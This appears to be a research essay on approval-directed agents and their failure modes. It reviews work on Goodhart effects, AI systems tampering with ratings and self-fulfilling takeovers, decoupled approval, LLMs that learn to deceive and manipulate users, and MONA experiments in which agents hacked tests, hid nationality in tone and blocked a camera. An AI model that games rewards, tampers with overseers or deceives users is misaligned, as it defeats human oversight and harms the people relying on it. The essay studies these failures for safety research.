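*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why optimising an imperfect reward often helps at first and then does harm. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. With finitely many states and actions, these lists of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the policies that never act at random. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so any reward function corresponds to a direction through the solid. The angle between two such directions measures how far the rewards disagree, and it is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way.

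A simplified version has only two quantities, the amount of useful work Arthur does and the time it spends with the camera covered. The true total is 2 × work − covering, and the predicted total is 2 × work + covering. The directions in which these totals increase fastest are about 53° apart. Starting from zero, the fastest way to raise the predicted total is to add one unit of covering for every two units of work. This also raises the true total, because the work adds more than the covering subtracts.

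Now suppose there is only one unit of work to do. When Arthur reaches that limit, it has 0.5 units of covering, a predicted total of 2.5 and a true total of 1.5. After that, only more covering can raise the predicted total. At three units of covering, the predicted total is 5 and the true total is −1, which is worse than where Arthur started.

The limit on work is a face of the solid. In the analysis by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward always rises at first if the angle between the true and predicted rewards is less than 90° and the starting policy is in the interior. When the path reaches a face, it turns to follow it. The true reward can then fall only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the predicted reward and the perpendicular to that face, which is about 27° here. A larger angle doesn't guarantee a fall. For example, if the true total were 0.1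 × work + covering, the angle between the rewards would be about 58°, but the true total would keep rising along the face. Further optimisation takes the path to more faces, and a fall becomes more likely at each turn. A fall is less likely when the rewards disagree less.

To see how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated networks of states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the tests, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Because the reward functions were random, this shows that the effect doesn't need contrived rewards. But none of the proxies came from human ratings, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often learned approval would fail.

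The geometry also gives a stopping rule for someone who knows that the angle between the rewards is at most θ. They should stop when the gain in predicted reward, per unit of movement through the solid, falls below sin θ times the greatest possible rate. In the example, the rate is 2.24 until the work runs out and 1 afterwards, and the threshold is 1.79, so Arthur stops with its true total at 1.5. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. It is cautious because it guards against every true reward within the angle θ. If Hugh had slightly liked covered cameras, stopping early would have given up true reward unnecessarily. If the real angle is larger than θ, the rule may not help.

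Karwowski and colleagues also found that short-sighted agents had smaller falls, which is the most direct evidence here for choosing one step at a time. But the effect was small. On a scale where the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, their fitted line puts the average fall at about 0.003 when γ is near 0 and 0.010 when it is near 1. Differences in γ account for at most 1% of the variation. They also used the same γ to measure the true reward, so they judged each short-sighted agent by a short-sighted standard. We therefore can't infer from this result how well such an agent serves someone who cares about the long run.

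### How small mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations

An approval-directed agent can also reach situations where its predictor is inaccurate without aiming for them. The best-known analysis of how this happens comes from imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert using recordings of the expert's actions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the learner's errors compound, and that the bound on its loss grows with the square of the number of steps.

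Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the expert meets. One mistake can take it into a situation the expert never met, where it has no examples to follow and may keep making mistakes until the end. Over T steps, a learner that always recovers after a mistake makes Tε mistakes on average, but one that doesn't can make up to T²ε. With 100 steps and ε = 0.001, these values are 0.1 and 10. A learner that got every step wrong after its first mistake would make about 4.9 mistakes on average.

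The result also applies to an approval-directed agent if Hugh's top-rated action in each situation is treated as the expert's action. Suppose Arthur picks a different action with probability ε in the situations that would arise if he always took the top-rated one. The same bound then applies, so the worst case is still quadratic even though Arthur chooses one step at a time.

Arthur may do better than the bound, because its second choice is often nearly as good as Hugh's first. Ratings can also cover actions that no expert would demonstrate. Hugh can say that he would approve of Arthur reporting a payment sent to the wrong account, even if Hugh has never made that mistake and recordings of his own banking therefore don't show how to recover from it.

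On the other hand, the predictor is least reliable on unfamiliar actions, and Arthur favours the ones it overrates because it picks the action with the highest predicted approval. Unfamiliar actions tend to lead to unfamiliar situations, so Arthur could drift away from its training data faster than an ordinary accuracy test would suggest. The relevant ε is the error rate on the actions Arthur chooses, which can be much higher than the error rate on a typical list of rated actions.

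*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives conditions under which the loss grows only in proportion to T. Its bound is uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most extra loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. To lower ε, the paper's method, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. Christiano's scheme, in which Hugh can rate any action at any time, could provide similar data if Hugh rates actions in the situations Arthur actually encounters. But u has to be small too. A clumsy letter does little harm if Hugh can write a better one the next day. Permanently covering the camera spoils every remaining step, so u grows with T and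 the bound is quadratic again.

Later work found that quadratic growth is less typical than the worst case suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses learners trained to maximise the probability they give to the expert's recorded actions. The bound on such a learner's loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps, even without new advice from the expert, if the expert acts deterministically, the learner uses one policy for all steps and the set of policies it can learn includes the expert's. In experiments with a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the loss as a share of the total reward didn't grow with the length of the task. Quadratic growth can still be unavoidable when the expert sometimes acts at random. The assumption that the learner can represent the expert exactly is also a strong one for approval, because a predictor trained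 on Hugh's hasty evening ratings may never match his considered ones.

Small changes in behaviour at each step can therefore produce large changes in where an agent ends up. If Arthur has a 0.1% chance of covering the camera at each step, it has about a 10% chance of doing so within 100 steps. At 5% per step, the chance is over 99%. A penalty on how far Arthur's action probabilities move from those of a trusted policy might be small for this increase, although Arthur now spends most of its time in the room with the camera covered.

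*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared that kind of penalty on action probabilities with one on changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. When agents optimised faulty rewards in several test environments, penalising changes in visits led to better true performance in all of them. In some environments, the researchers struggled to set the penalty on action probabilities to prevent the agent from exploiting the faulty reward while still allowing a worthwhile improvement.

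## Can an agent gain by changing the ratings it learns from?

In the examples so far, Hugh's ratings stayed the same whatever Arthur did, but an agent's actions can also affect the ratings. Arthur might flatter Hugh, hide a mistake from him or break into the terminal where he enters his scores. If engineers trained the predictor once and never updated it, an approval-directed Arthur would gain nothing by changing the ratings, because later ratings couldn't affect Â. But the predictor would go out of date. If it keeps learning from new ratings, Arthur's behaviour can distort the predictor's training data and cause new errors.

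In Christiano's scheme for learning from examples, an agent could gain by changing its ratings, because the agent, Arthur, updates its model whenever the human, Hugh, enters a rating. The essay on Arbital nevertheless claims that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments," a claim that readers challenged in the comments.

### Two ways to affect a rating

One commenter objected that Arthur looked like a short-sighted version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximize its total reward. Suppose Arthur found an argument that would change Hugh's values so that he gave Arthur the highest rating. Even an agent that considered only its next rating would show Hugh the argument.

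Christiano replied that an action can affect approval both by being the action Hugh rates and by changing how he rates. One-step AIXI accounts for both effects, while Arthur ignores the change in Hugh's standards. In Christiano's example, action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 above X. If X would normally get 0.5, the ratings are as follows.

| | Hugh's rating of X | Hugh's rating of Y |
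|---|---|---|
| If Arthur does Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| If Arthur does X | 0.7 | 0.8 |

One-step AIXI compares the 0.7 it would receive for doing X with the 0.6 it would receive for doing Y, so it does X. Arthur compares the ratings that Hugh, in the same state, would give both actions. If Arthur thinks it will do X with probability p, it expects a rating of 0.5 + 0.2p for X and 0.6 + 0.2p for Y. The expected rating for Y is 0.1 higher whatever p is, so Arthur does Y.

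This works only if Hugh sometimes rates actions that Arthur didn't take, as Christiano acknowledged. If Hugh rated only what Arthur did, his records would show 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y. A predictor fitted to those records would reverse the ranking and put X first. Arthur would still choose the action with the highest predicted approval, but that would now be X.

### Takeovers that justify themselves

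The commenter asked again about the argument that changes Hugh's values, which Christiano called a hack. He replied that four ratings matter, because Hugh before the hack and Hugh after it can each rate both options. With some numbers filled in, they might be:

| | Rating of doing nothing | Rating of the hack |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh before the hack | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after the hack | 0.2 | 1.0 |

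One-step AIXI compares 0.8 with 1.0 and hacks Hugh. Arthur's choice depends on how likely it thinks it is to carry out the hack. If that probability is p, Arthur expects 0.8 − 0.6p for doing nothing and 0.1 + 0.9p for the hack, so it hacks Hugh if p is above about 0.47. (Christiano's comment attaches the two probabilities the wrong way round, but he draws the right conclusion.)

Arthur therefore has a good reason to hack Hugh if it is sure it will, but none if it is sure it won't. Christiano called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. He didn't think Arthur had any built-in incentive to take over, but he accepted that Arthur could create one by expecting to. Which belief it ended up with might depend on low-level details of the agent. If Hugh can enter ratings for past actions, Arthur may also predict that it will later escape and enter ratings that favour escaping, and then act on those predicted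 ratings now.

Christiano's remedy was to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action hadn't happened. Arthur then compares a rating of 0.8 for leaving Hugh alone with 0.1 for hacking him, and leaves him alone regardless of which action it expects to take. The remaining difficulty is that the predictor has to learn how an unhacked Hugh would rate a hack, preferably without seeing an example of one.

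Other people can exploit the same weakness. Someone who displaced Hugh could give high ratings to the actions that had helped them do it. According to the Arbital essay, Arthur might respond to such ratings as soon as it expected them, and in the worst case its response could give the intruder access. This could happen without Arthur wanting a takeover, as long as it correctly predicted who would enter the ratings. Christiano considered outsiders the main remaining vulnerability.

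A short horizon offers little protection if a single action can do a lot. One commenter described an action that starts a network attack, cuts Hugh off from his terminal and then takes as long as necessary to seize it. Christiano answered that designers could make each action too small to contain a whole takeover plan. If Hugh rates complete plans instead, the problem returns, but he can watch the plan unfold and take other precautions. Another commenter pointed out that even a small action, such as moving a foot, could be the first step towards releasing a virus. Small actions therefore protect Hugh only if he can tell what a series of them will lead to.

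### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned Christiano's requirement for ratings of untaken actions into a training method. At each step:

- The agent observes its situation and draws an action to carry out from its current policy.
- It draws another action from the same policy, independently, and sends that one to the overseer for rating. This is the query.
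- It carries out the first action, which may tamper with the rating system.
- It receives the overseer's rating of the query, including any effect of the tampering.
- Training makes the query more or less likely in future, depending on that rating. The action that the agent carried out gets no credit.

In ordinary approval training, the overseer rates the same action that the agent carries out, so an action that inflates ratings raises its own rating. Under decoupling, the agent chooses separately which action to ask about, and the inflated rating goes to that action.

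To see why a uniform inflation has no effect on average, write the rating received as A(k) + c, where k is the query and c is the amount that tampering adds. Let g(k) be the change to the policy's parameters that makes k more likely. The update is proportional to the rating times g(k), and its average is

E[(A(k) + c) × g(k)] = E[A(k) × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)].

The second term splits into two averages because the agent draws the query independently of the action that causes c. The average of g(k) is zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the policy does X 90% of the time and Y 10%. A query about X then pushes the policy towards X by 0.1, and a query about Y pushes it towards Y by 0.9. Queries about X are nine times as common, so the pushes cancel on average. The second term is therefore zero, which leaves only the term with the true approval.

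In Christiano's example with decoupling, a policy that does X with probability p gets average ratings of 0.5 + 0.2p for queries about X and 0.6 + 0.2p for queries about Y. Arthur worked out the same values by reasoning about its own behaviour. Training moves the policy towards Y, which has the higher average. Without decoupling, the averages are 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y, so training moves the policy towards X.

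The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every query. Uesato and colleagues concede that this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions in particular raise the ratings of queries about themselves. They call these actions self-aggrandizing, and the hack is one of them. With the numbers above, decoupled training discourages the hack if the policy chooses it less than 47% of the time and encourages it otherwise. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may still work when such actions are rare enough. The more an action can raise its own rating, the rarer it must be. If Hugh's scale had no upper limit and he rated the hack at 100 afterwards, the threshold would fall to about 0.7%.

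They also assume that the overseer's uncorrupted ratings are accurate and reflect the long-run consequences of each action. Decoupling may make such ratings harder to give, since Hugh has to judge what would have happened if Arthur had done something else.

Uesato and colleagues' 2020 experiments took place in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The world stored each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or carry. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the rating the agent saw ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

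| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The reward-maximising agent was trained with Q-learning, a standard training method, and had a tampering rate of 78%. With the same method, training on approval one step at a time cut the rate to 26%, and decoupling cut it further to 12%. The approval agents tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for them. When the decoupled agent was trained with policy gradients, another standard method, its rate was 6%, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

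The researchers also tried penalising tampering. They trained a detector on labelled recordings, and it stopped 98% of episodes when they tested it on a tampering agent that wasn't in its training data. But when they trained a new agent with the detector's output as a penalty, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode.

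These results average only two training runs per agent, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. The experiment therefore tested whether agents would corrupt good ratings before learning from them, but not what happens when the ratings or the predictor are poor from the start. Later work has continued to train agents on approval for each step. In MONA, a method that David Lindner described on the podcast AXRP (2025), an action's reward combines its immediate result with a rating of how sensible the action looks in the long run.

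### Language models that learn to manipulate users

Decoupling can't help when the text a person rates is what misleads them. This applies to language models trained on user feedback, because the user reads a reply and then gives it a thumbs up or down.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, they trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth, then used the updated model to generate conversations for the next round.

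There were four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits, and the model learned to give it. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, asked about selling stolen medication, and the model advised her on how to avoid detection.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.
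- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

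In the therapy setting, the researchers then had most users mark the model down for encouraging bad habits. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and treated everyone else properly. It learned to target users who liked red even when favourite colour was the only difference between the groups. When both groups began with identical messages, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation and was less precise. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who would reward this and in 20% of those with users who wouldn't.

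The safeguards worked poorly:

- Mixing in safety-training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it did improve the models' scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, so they looked safer than they were.
- Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but no version worked well everywhere. In the booking setting, the filtered model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

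The standard tests also missed much of the harmful behaviour in models trained without safeguards. When 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the trained model scored no differently from the original. In their written reasoning, models almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, so an overseer who read it might not have noticed the problem either.

Williams and colleagues call most of this behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than tampering, because the model exploits a flaw in how people rate without changing their standards. Each therapy conversation ended after one reply, so the model had no later rating to influence. A user who wanted encouragement would probably also rate an encouraging reply highly if it were shown as a hypothetical query, in which case decoupling wouldn't fix the problem. The problem is closer to raters making mistakes than to tampering.

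The advice setting comes closer to Christiano's worry. The model's first message affected what the user did, and users who went ahead with the harmful activity had a good time and tended to rate the next message higher. Training used the average rating over both messages, so the model could gain by changing a later rating. An approval-directed agent trained on each message's own rating would lack that incentive. The researchers also tried conversations of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but training was so unstable that this provides little evidence about longer horizons.

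Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including the booking tool that always fails and the harmful choices that make users happy. The experiments used simulated users and small models from 2024, so they can't show how often the problem occurs in real products. The 2% result weakens the objection that most people give sensible ratings, because a model can still learn to exploit the few who don't.

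### Retraining on influenced ratings

Engineers have a good reason to keep collecting ratings, because a predictor fitted to one policy's outputs may be inaccurate on the next policy's outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that even unlimited ratings of the old outputs might not solve this. If the predictor can't represent human ratings exactly, the version that best fits the old outputs is generally not the one that best fits the new ones.

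Retraining the predictor on new outputs reduces its error but creates a loop, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The predictor shapes the policy, the policy determines which outputs people rate, and those ratings shape the next predictor. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes where such a loop might settle, which is at a predictor that stays the same after engineers optimise a policy against it and retrain it on the results. The loop may not reach this point quickly, because a small change in the predictor can produce a large change in the policy.

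If the agent can also change the ratings, a stable predictor may be badly wrong. Suppose Arthur's first predictor mistakenly gives the hack 0.9, compared with 0.8 for doing nothing. Arthur hacks Hugh, who now rates the hack 1.0 and doing nothing 0.2. Engineers retrain the predictor on these ratings. Its error against the given ratings, H, is then zero, so further retraining changes nothing, but it rates the hack 0.9 higher than Hugh would have before he was hacked. Ordinarily, Hugh would give an overrated action a low rating after seeing it, and the predictor would improve. The hack prevents that correction, so an initial error can become permanent.

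Mixing ratings from different periods can also mislead a predictor, even if tampering shifts every rating equally and the agent chooses its queries independently. Suppose Arthur does X 10% of the time in January and 90% in February, and the queries are in the same proportions.

| | Average rating of X | Average rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| February | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Both months together | 0.66 | 0.64 |

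Y's average rating is 0.1 higher than X's in each month, but X's is higher overall because most of its ratings come from February, when Arthur's behaviour had inflated all the ratings. Uesato and colleagues found the same effect in their Q-learning method, which averages ratings over time while the policy changes. Their correction gives more weight to ratings of actions that the agent was unlikely to query. Here it would restore the averages to 0.6 for X and 0.7 for Y. In a simple two-action test, Q-learning with the correction favoured the right action for more than 80% of the training steps in 98 of 100 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling.

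Engineers could avoid the loop by having Arthur consult only a model of Hugh as he is now. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) explains the idea using terms that Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, set out in 2018. The present human judges any plan to brainwash him and will usually reject it, even though his brainwashed future self would approve. But no person could judge the billions of plans an agent might consider, so the agent needs a learned model of the person. The essay leaves open what happens when the model's judgments differ from the real person's. Any mistake the model makes about brainwashing will remain unless engineers update it, and to do that they need ratings that Hugh gives before Arthur has influenced him.

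## What happened in experiments when exact approval was replaced by a learned version?

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a method for training agents on an overseer's approval one step at a time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In one, they could compute approval exactly, and their agents completed the task without cheating. When an independent researcher replaced the exact approval with a learned version, his best agent didn't cheat either, but it completed the task only 12% of the time.

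### The training objective

Under MONA, the overseer forecasts how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. Training makes an action more likely when its immediate reward, rᴵ, plus the overseer's forecast, rᴬ, is high. The two methods maximise different quantities:

- MONA: rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ)
- Ordinary reinforcement learning: the expected value of r(sₜ, aₜ) + γr(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ²r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …, up to the last step

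Ordinary training credits an action for later rewards even if nobody foresaw them, while MONA credits it only for what the overseer expects. The overseer may consult experts or spend weeks on research before making a forecast, but must not base the forecast on the action's actual result.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. A multi-step hack, such as covering a camera in order to cheat later, needs at least two steps that don't increase the reward separately. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later situations or ratings, because neither appears in its objective. The agent can still gain by making its current action look better than it is.

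Two theorems also show that MONA needn't make an agent less capable if the forecasts are good enough. If each forecast equals the total reward that a perfect agent would go on to collect, the MONA agent behaves optimally. If the forecasts instead assume that a less able expert will take over after the action, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Neither theorem covers inaccurate forecasts.

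### Language models as overseers

Two of the three experiments already used a learned overseer, because a language model gave the ratings. In the first, called test-driven development, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, solved programming problems in two steps:

- It wrote ten tests for the program it was about to write. A fixed copy of the same model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but had no instructions to check whether they covered the whole problem.
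- It wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. This reward had ten times the weight of the rating for the tests.

The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at these problems for training to improve it. They trained it on 649 problems and judged the results with better tests that the model never saw. They ran each method ten times.

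After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. It scored lower than the ordinary agent on the tests the agents wrote themselves, but higher on the hidden tests. Both methods used the same ratings, and both agents tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training gave the tests credit for the program's later score.

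Suppose thorough tests earn 0.09 at the first step and the program then passes 70% of them, while trivial tests earn 0.08 and the program passes them all. Leaving aside the length penalty, the total reward is 0.79 for thorough tests and 1.08 for trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA favours thorough tests because it uses only the first-step reward to train that step.

MONA therefore relied on a small preference in the ratings. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told Filan, the host of AXRP, that the rater probably favoured comprehensive tests even though its instructions didn't mention them. He thought this was probably the main reason the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests. The team never tried a rater that judged correctness alone, which might even score trivial tests higher because they are easier to get right. Lindner argued that the rater is a fair stand-in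 for a person, since a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd. If so, the overseer has to rate the hack's first step a little below the honest alternative, but doesn't have to recognise the hack.

MONA does not protect against a hack that the agent can complete in one step. In this environment, the agent could write a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The penalty for long code discouraged this under both methods.

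The second experiment involved loan applications. The same model summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. The researchers generated the applications so that the correct answer always matched the applicant's nationality and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. Another copy of the model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

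The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 while almost never incurring the penalty. It had learned to describe English applicants, whom it was supposed to reject, in a more doubtful tone than Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without this change. These results held across five runs of each method.

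The ratings in this experiment covered only nationality, so they were a poor guide to what made a good summary. The MONA agent still reached the best score possible without using nationality, probably because the untrained model could already write a usable summary of a short application. A weak predictor of approval may do less damage when the agent starts out competent.

In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the ordinary agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still hid nationality in the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before they trained it. The penalty therefore mattered little, and the MONA agent's good behaviour in this experiment came more from separating the two steps than from the quality of the approval.

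That separation might not hold under stronger training. A summary can contain accidental traces of nationality, and the second step rewards the MONA agent for using any it can detect. Lindner thought that better training might teach the agent to use these traces, although he was unsure. They are more likely to be useful here, where a single fact decides the answer, than in a task that requires hiding more information.

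### Exact and noisy approval in Camera Dropbox

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 at every step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The researchers intended a reward of 1 for the first box and −1 for the second.

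The environment is small enough that Farquhar and colleagues could compute the best behaviour under the intended reward. To get exact approval, they used the total reward this behaviour would earn from each position as the overseer's forecast. An agent that looked one step ahead and relied on these forecasts learned the task without blocking the camera. Agents that optimised reward over more steps blocked the camera more often.

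The researchers then added random noise to the forecasts. At a horizon of one step, noisier approval made the agent fail at the task more often. A longer horizon could restore its performance, and even with large noise the researchers could find one at which the agent did well without hacking. This looks like graceful failure, although someone who didn't already know where hacking began would have struggled to choose that horizon.

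At the highest noise level described, agents with noisy approval avoided hacking less well across the range of horizons than agents with no approval at all. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, while one useful move changes the exact forecast by only about 0.01. The noisy approval probably drew agents towards the wrong positions by overrating some of them. Agents without approval were not drawn towards those positions, although they needed to plan further ahead before they could do the task.

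The noise was random, so the experiment can't show how often a biased predictor would lead even a one-step agent to block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether MONA worked only because its agents never came across the hack. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard training method, to train neural networks that started with a policy of always blocking the camera. MONA training with exact approval removed the hacking and taught the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as learning the task from scratch. They plotted the best of three runs and found the other two similar. They didn't repeat the experiment with noisy approval.

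In another version of the grid, the agent had to use one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could plan before it started hacking. Outside a toy environment, nobody knows in advance how many steps a hack will take. Even a short horizon may not prevent hacking, since the first steps of a hack may earn good ratings for other reasons.

### When approval depends on results

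Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of possible sources for the overseer's forecast. These are generally less safe the more approval depends on the results an agent achieves.

| How the overseer rates an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how much it would help if the overseer finished the task | The agent gets no credit for starting plans that the overseer couldn't complete |
| Predicts how much it would help if the agent finished the task | The agent gets no credit for useful actions whose value the overseer can't see |
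| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that a hack will produce it |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | The agent can learn hacks that work in the simulator |
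| Has the agent finish the task for real and uses the result | This is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the second option. To see what happens further down the table, the researchers gave each of the loan agent's summaries to a separate copy of the model, which they didn't train, and used the score for that copy's decision as the summary's rating. The agent soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the copy's decisions followed that signal. Changing an applicant's nationality again changed the decisions. Training on one step at a time didn't prevent the hack, because the rating for that step already included the result of the copy's decision.

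Task results are often the easiest data to collect for training a model of approval. Engineers could train a predictor on thousands of finished tasks without asking anybody to judge a single action. If it learned to predict scores accurately, it would give high ratings to the first steps of successful hacks. It could therefore become less safe as it got better at predicting scores rather than considered approval.

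Filan made a related objection in his interview with Lindner. He argued that the danger comes from an overseer who can foresee that an action will lead to a high score, but not the bad way in which the agent will get it. For example, the overseer might correctly expect a company set up by the agent to be profitable, but not realise that the profits will come from fraud. An overseer who didn't foresee the high score would give the action no special credit, and one who understood the whole plan would reject it as a hack. If Filan is right, improving a poor predictor could increase the risk before reducing it.

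Lindner agreed that a prediction market could fail in this way, but he thought human overseers would more often miss the high score or see what was wrong with the plan. Farquhar and colleagues left testing the whole range of options in a realistic setting to later work.

### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began testing these options in the grid environment. He built exact, noisy and deliberately misspecified approval, as well as two learned versions. For the learned versions, he sampled episodes and trained two simple classifiers on the time, position and action at each step. One estimated the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The approval for an action was the first probability minus the second. In the second learned version, he also calibrated the classifiers, which means adjusting their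 outputs so that events with an estimated probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time.

Heath compared his best result with figures that the original team had released.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

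The first two rows confirm what the original team's data contain, but Heath didn't repeat those long training runs. The third row comes from a calibrated version that learned from 512 examples, with an agent that looked one step ahead. None of the agents he trained on learned approval returned to frequent hacking, including those that looked four steps ahead. Most of them failed at the task.

The 0% in the last row is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack. In this grid the hack takes more skill than the task, since the agent has to put one box in front of the camera and then get both boxes into the hole. An agent that gets one box in on 12% of its attempts would rarely manage this, even if its approval did nothing to discourage it. Its average reward was −0.363 by the intended standard. An agent that wandered for all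 50 steps without scoring would get −0.5, so this one probably wandered most of the time.

The low success rate is equally hard to interpret. Heath's training runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps. If each training step is one move in the grid, as is normal in the software he used, 1,536 steps amount to about 31 full-length episodes, and a million steps amount to 20,000. After 31 episodes, an agent trained with exact approval might also have performed poorly, and an agent given ordinary training might not yet have learned to hack. The gap between 11.9% and 99.9% therefore doesn't measure how much ability an agent loses when a learned model replaces exact approval.

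Heath suggests that the main engineering problem is now to build learned approval informative enough to teach the task. He may be right, but his results don't show whether the problem was a bad predictor or a short training run. He also says the classifiers may have been too weak to train any coherent behaviour, including hacking. In that case, the absence of hacking isn't evidence that MONA restrains an agent trained on learned approval.

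To learn the probability of hacking, the classifiers also needed training episodes with the hacks already labelled, which MONA is supposed to do without. The original method was meant for overseers who can't recognise a hack. If an overseer can label hacks reliably, engineers could penalise the hacks directly under ordinary training.

Heath rightly describes his work as a pilot. He ran most settings only once, so chance could have affected any of the figures. He discloses that AI agents wrote parts of the code and carried out some of the experiments, and he has published the code and settings so that others can repeat the experiments. His paper is a single-author preprint about one environment, whereas Farquhar and colleagues published theirs at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which is peer-reviewed.

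### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would train agents on learned approval for about as long as the original agents, and compare them with agents trained under the same conditions with ordinary training and with exact approval. Ordinary training would have to produce frequent hacking, and exact approval would have to produce agents that do the task. Without both results, a low rate of hacking under learned approval could again mean that the agents had learned little. Researchers would then need to measure how often agents hack once they are skilled enough to.

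Starting from the policy that always blocks the camera could remove much of this uncertainty, because that agent can already hack. If training with learned approval led it to push in one box and stop, the approval would be guiding it successfully. If it kept hacking, the approval would be too weak or would favour the wrong actions. If it stopped hacking but also stopped doing the task, that would show that learned approval can suppress behaviour without replacing it with something useful.

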